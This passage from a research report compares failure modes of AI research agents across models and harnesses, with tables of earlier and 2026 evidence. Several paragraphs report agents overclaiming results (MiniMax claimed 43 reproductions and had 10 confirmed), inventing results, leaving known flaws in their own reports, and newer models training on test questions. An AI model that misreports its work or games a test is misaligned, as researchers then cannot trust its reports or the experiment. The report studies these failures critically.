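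The accuracy of agents' reports varies widely between models. In *RECLAIM*, MiniMax claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek claimed 19, and the grader confirmed 27. Muse Spark and Qwen together claimed 66 and had 36 confirmed, so overclaiming wasn't limited to the weakest agent. Invented results seem rarer in some strong models. Fei and colleagues' judge found them in 3 of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 runs, compared with 36 of Qwen3.7 Max's.

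There is almost no older evidence on seed noise to compare with. The best speedrun agents measured it, but some strong models still rely on single runs. After repairing the LayerNorm Scaling code, DeepSeek trained one model with the method and one without. Their perplexities differed by 0.14, while the paper had reported a difference of 0.97. A gap of 0.14 is about 0.006 in loss, which seed noise can easily produce in a small language model. The experiment therefore can't show that the method works, even though DeepSeek reproduced the target number.

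### The five failures compared

The table below combines these results with evidence from the earlier sections. The last column gives the confidence in the direction of change.

| Failure | Earlier evidence | 2026 evidence | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck on crashes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's broken speedrun scripts outnumbered working ones in 2025 | 6 of 245 runs on smaller tasks had no valid score; stronger agents in *RECLAIM* had far fewer runs without a number | Faded, though not on large or unfamiliar systems | Fairly high |
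| Silent bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same fine-tuning mistake on all five seeds | Newer agents delivered no failed model in 38 episodes, but on easier tasks; stronger agents checked more but still measured the wrong thing | Mixed | Low |
| Stopping too soon | Five of six models often stopped early on PaperBench in 2025 | Failed *RECLAIM* runs used 29% of their budget; GPT-6 Astra kept to a requested time far better than Claude Fable 5.1 | Persists in many models | Moderate |
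| Losing track of experiments | Early context compaction sharply lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept their scores; agents still repeated recorded failures | Partly faded | Low |
| Misreading noise | No comparable counts | The best speedrun agents measured noise and repeated close tests; weaker ones trusted single seeds | Probably fading in the strongest models | Low |

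Confidence is low in three rows mainly because the older and newer studies used different tasks. For noise, the comparison is between strong and weak models of the same period.

### Did the models improve, or the harnesses?

In the speedrun, changing the model mattered more than changing the coding tool. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's own harness and 2,974 in Kimi Code, a difference of 44 steps, which is smaller than the typical difference between two runs of one model. After the first day, the two were 10 steps apart. Over the same period, the five models with a 24-hour result in Claude Code ranged from 3,010 to 3,205 steps, a difference of 195.

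This comparison covers only one model in two harnesses, both capable coding tools with the same rules for launching runs and claiming records, so it doesn't show that harnesses in general make little difference. Prime Intellect also thought its own harness encouraged agents to test ideas in small simulations before using the GPUs, so a harness can change how an agent works without changing its score much.

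In Lim and colleagues' results, by contrast, changing the model made almost no difference. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 48.6 percent of the gap to the finished model and GLM-5.2 closed 47.1 percent. Adding the journal, the advice and the second agent raised Opus's figure to 75.1 percent. The improved version also used about two to nine times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

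The two studies are compatible because one moved Kimi K3 from one general tool to another, while the other gave Opus information and criticism that it hadn't had before. A harness seems to help most when it supplies something the agent lacks. The shared bug registry listed the calls that would fail on the agents' machine, and *ComputeWise* launched jobs according to a plan that the agent had written, so in both cases the model had less to remember or watch.

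Agents don't always act on the right information when they are given it. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, Opus adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions for improving the current strategy but none of its 21 suggestions for changing the strategy. On one task, Opus wrote a script for a different training method but never ran it. A harness could force the agent to run the script, but its designer would need to know when that was worthwhile.

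Fei and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight pairs of model and harness. Their experiment can't establish this, because no model ran in more than one harness (six ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini's tool) and all eight pairs followed the same procedure. The agent reviewed its own report, and nothing required it to fix what it found, so the failure to correct known flaws could come from the procedure as much as from the models. Fei and colleagues suggest rejecting a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

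A newer model isn't always the safer choice for a given harness. Before their main experiment, Lim and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They went back to Opus 4.6 because the newer models' results either varied too much or came from training on the test questions. Training on test questions may be gaming rather than an honest failure, but it still ruins the experiment. On the speedrun, where agents couldn't change the data, the same three models all finished in the top five.
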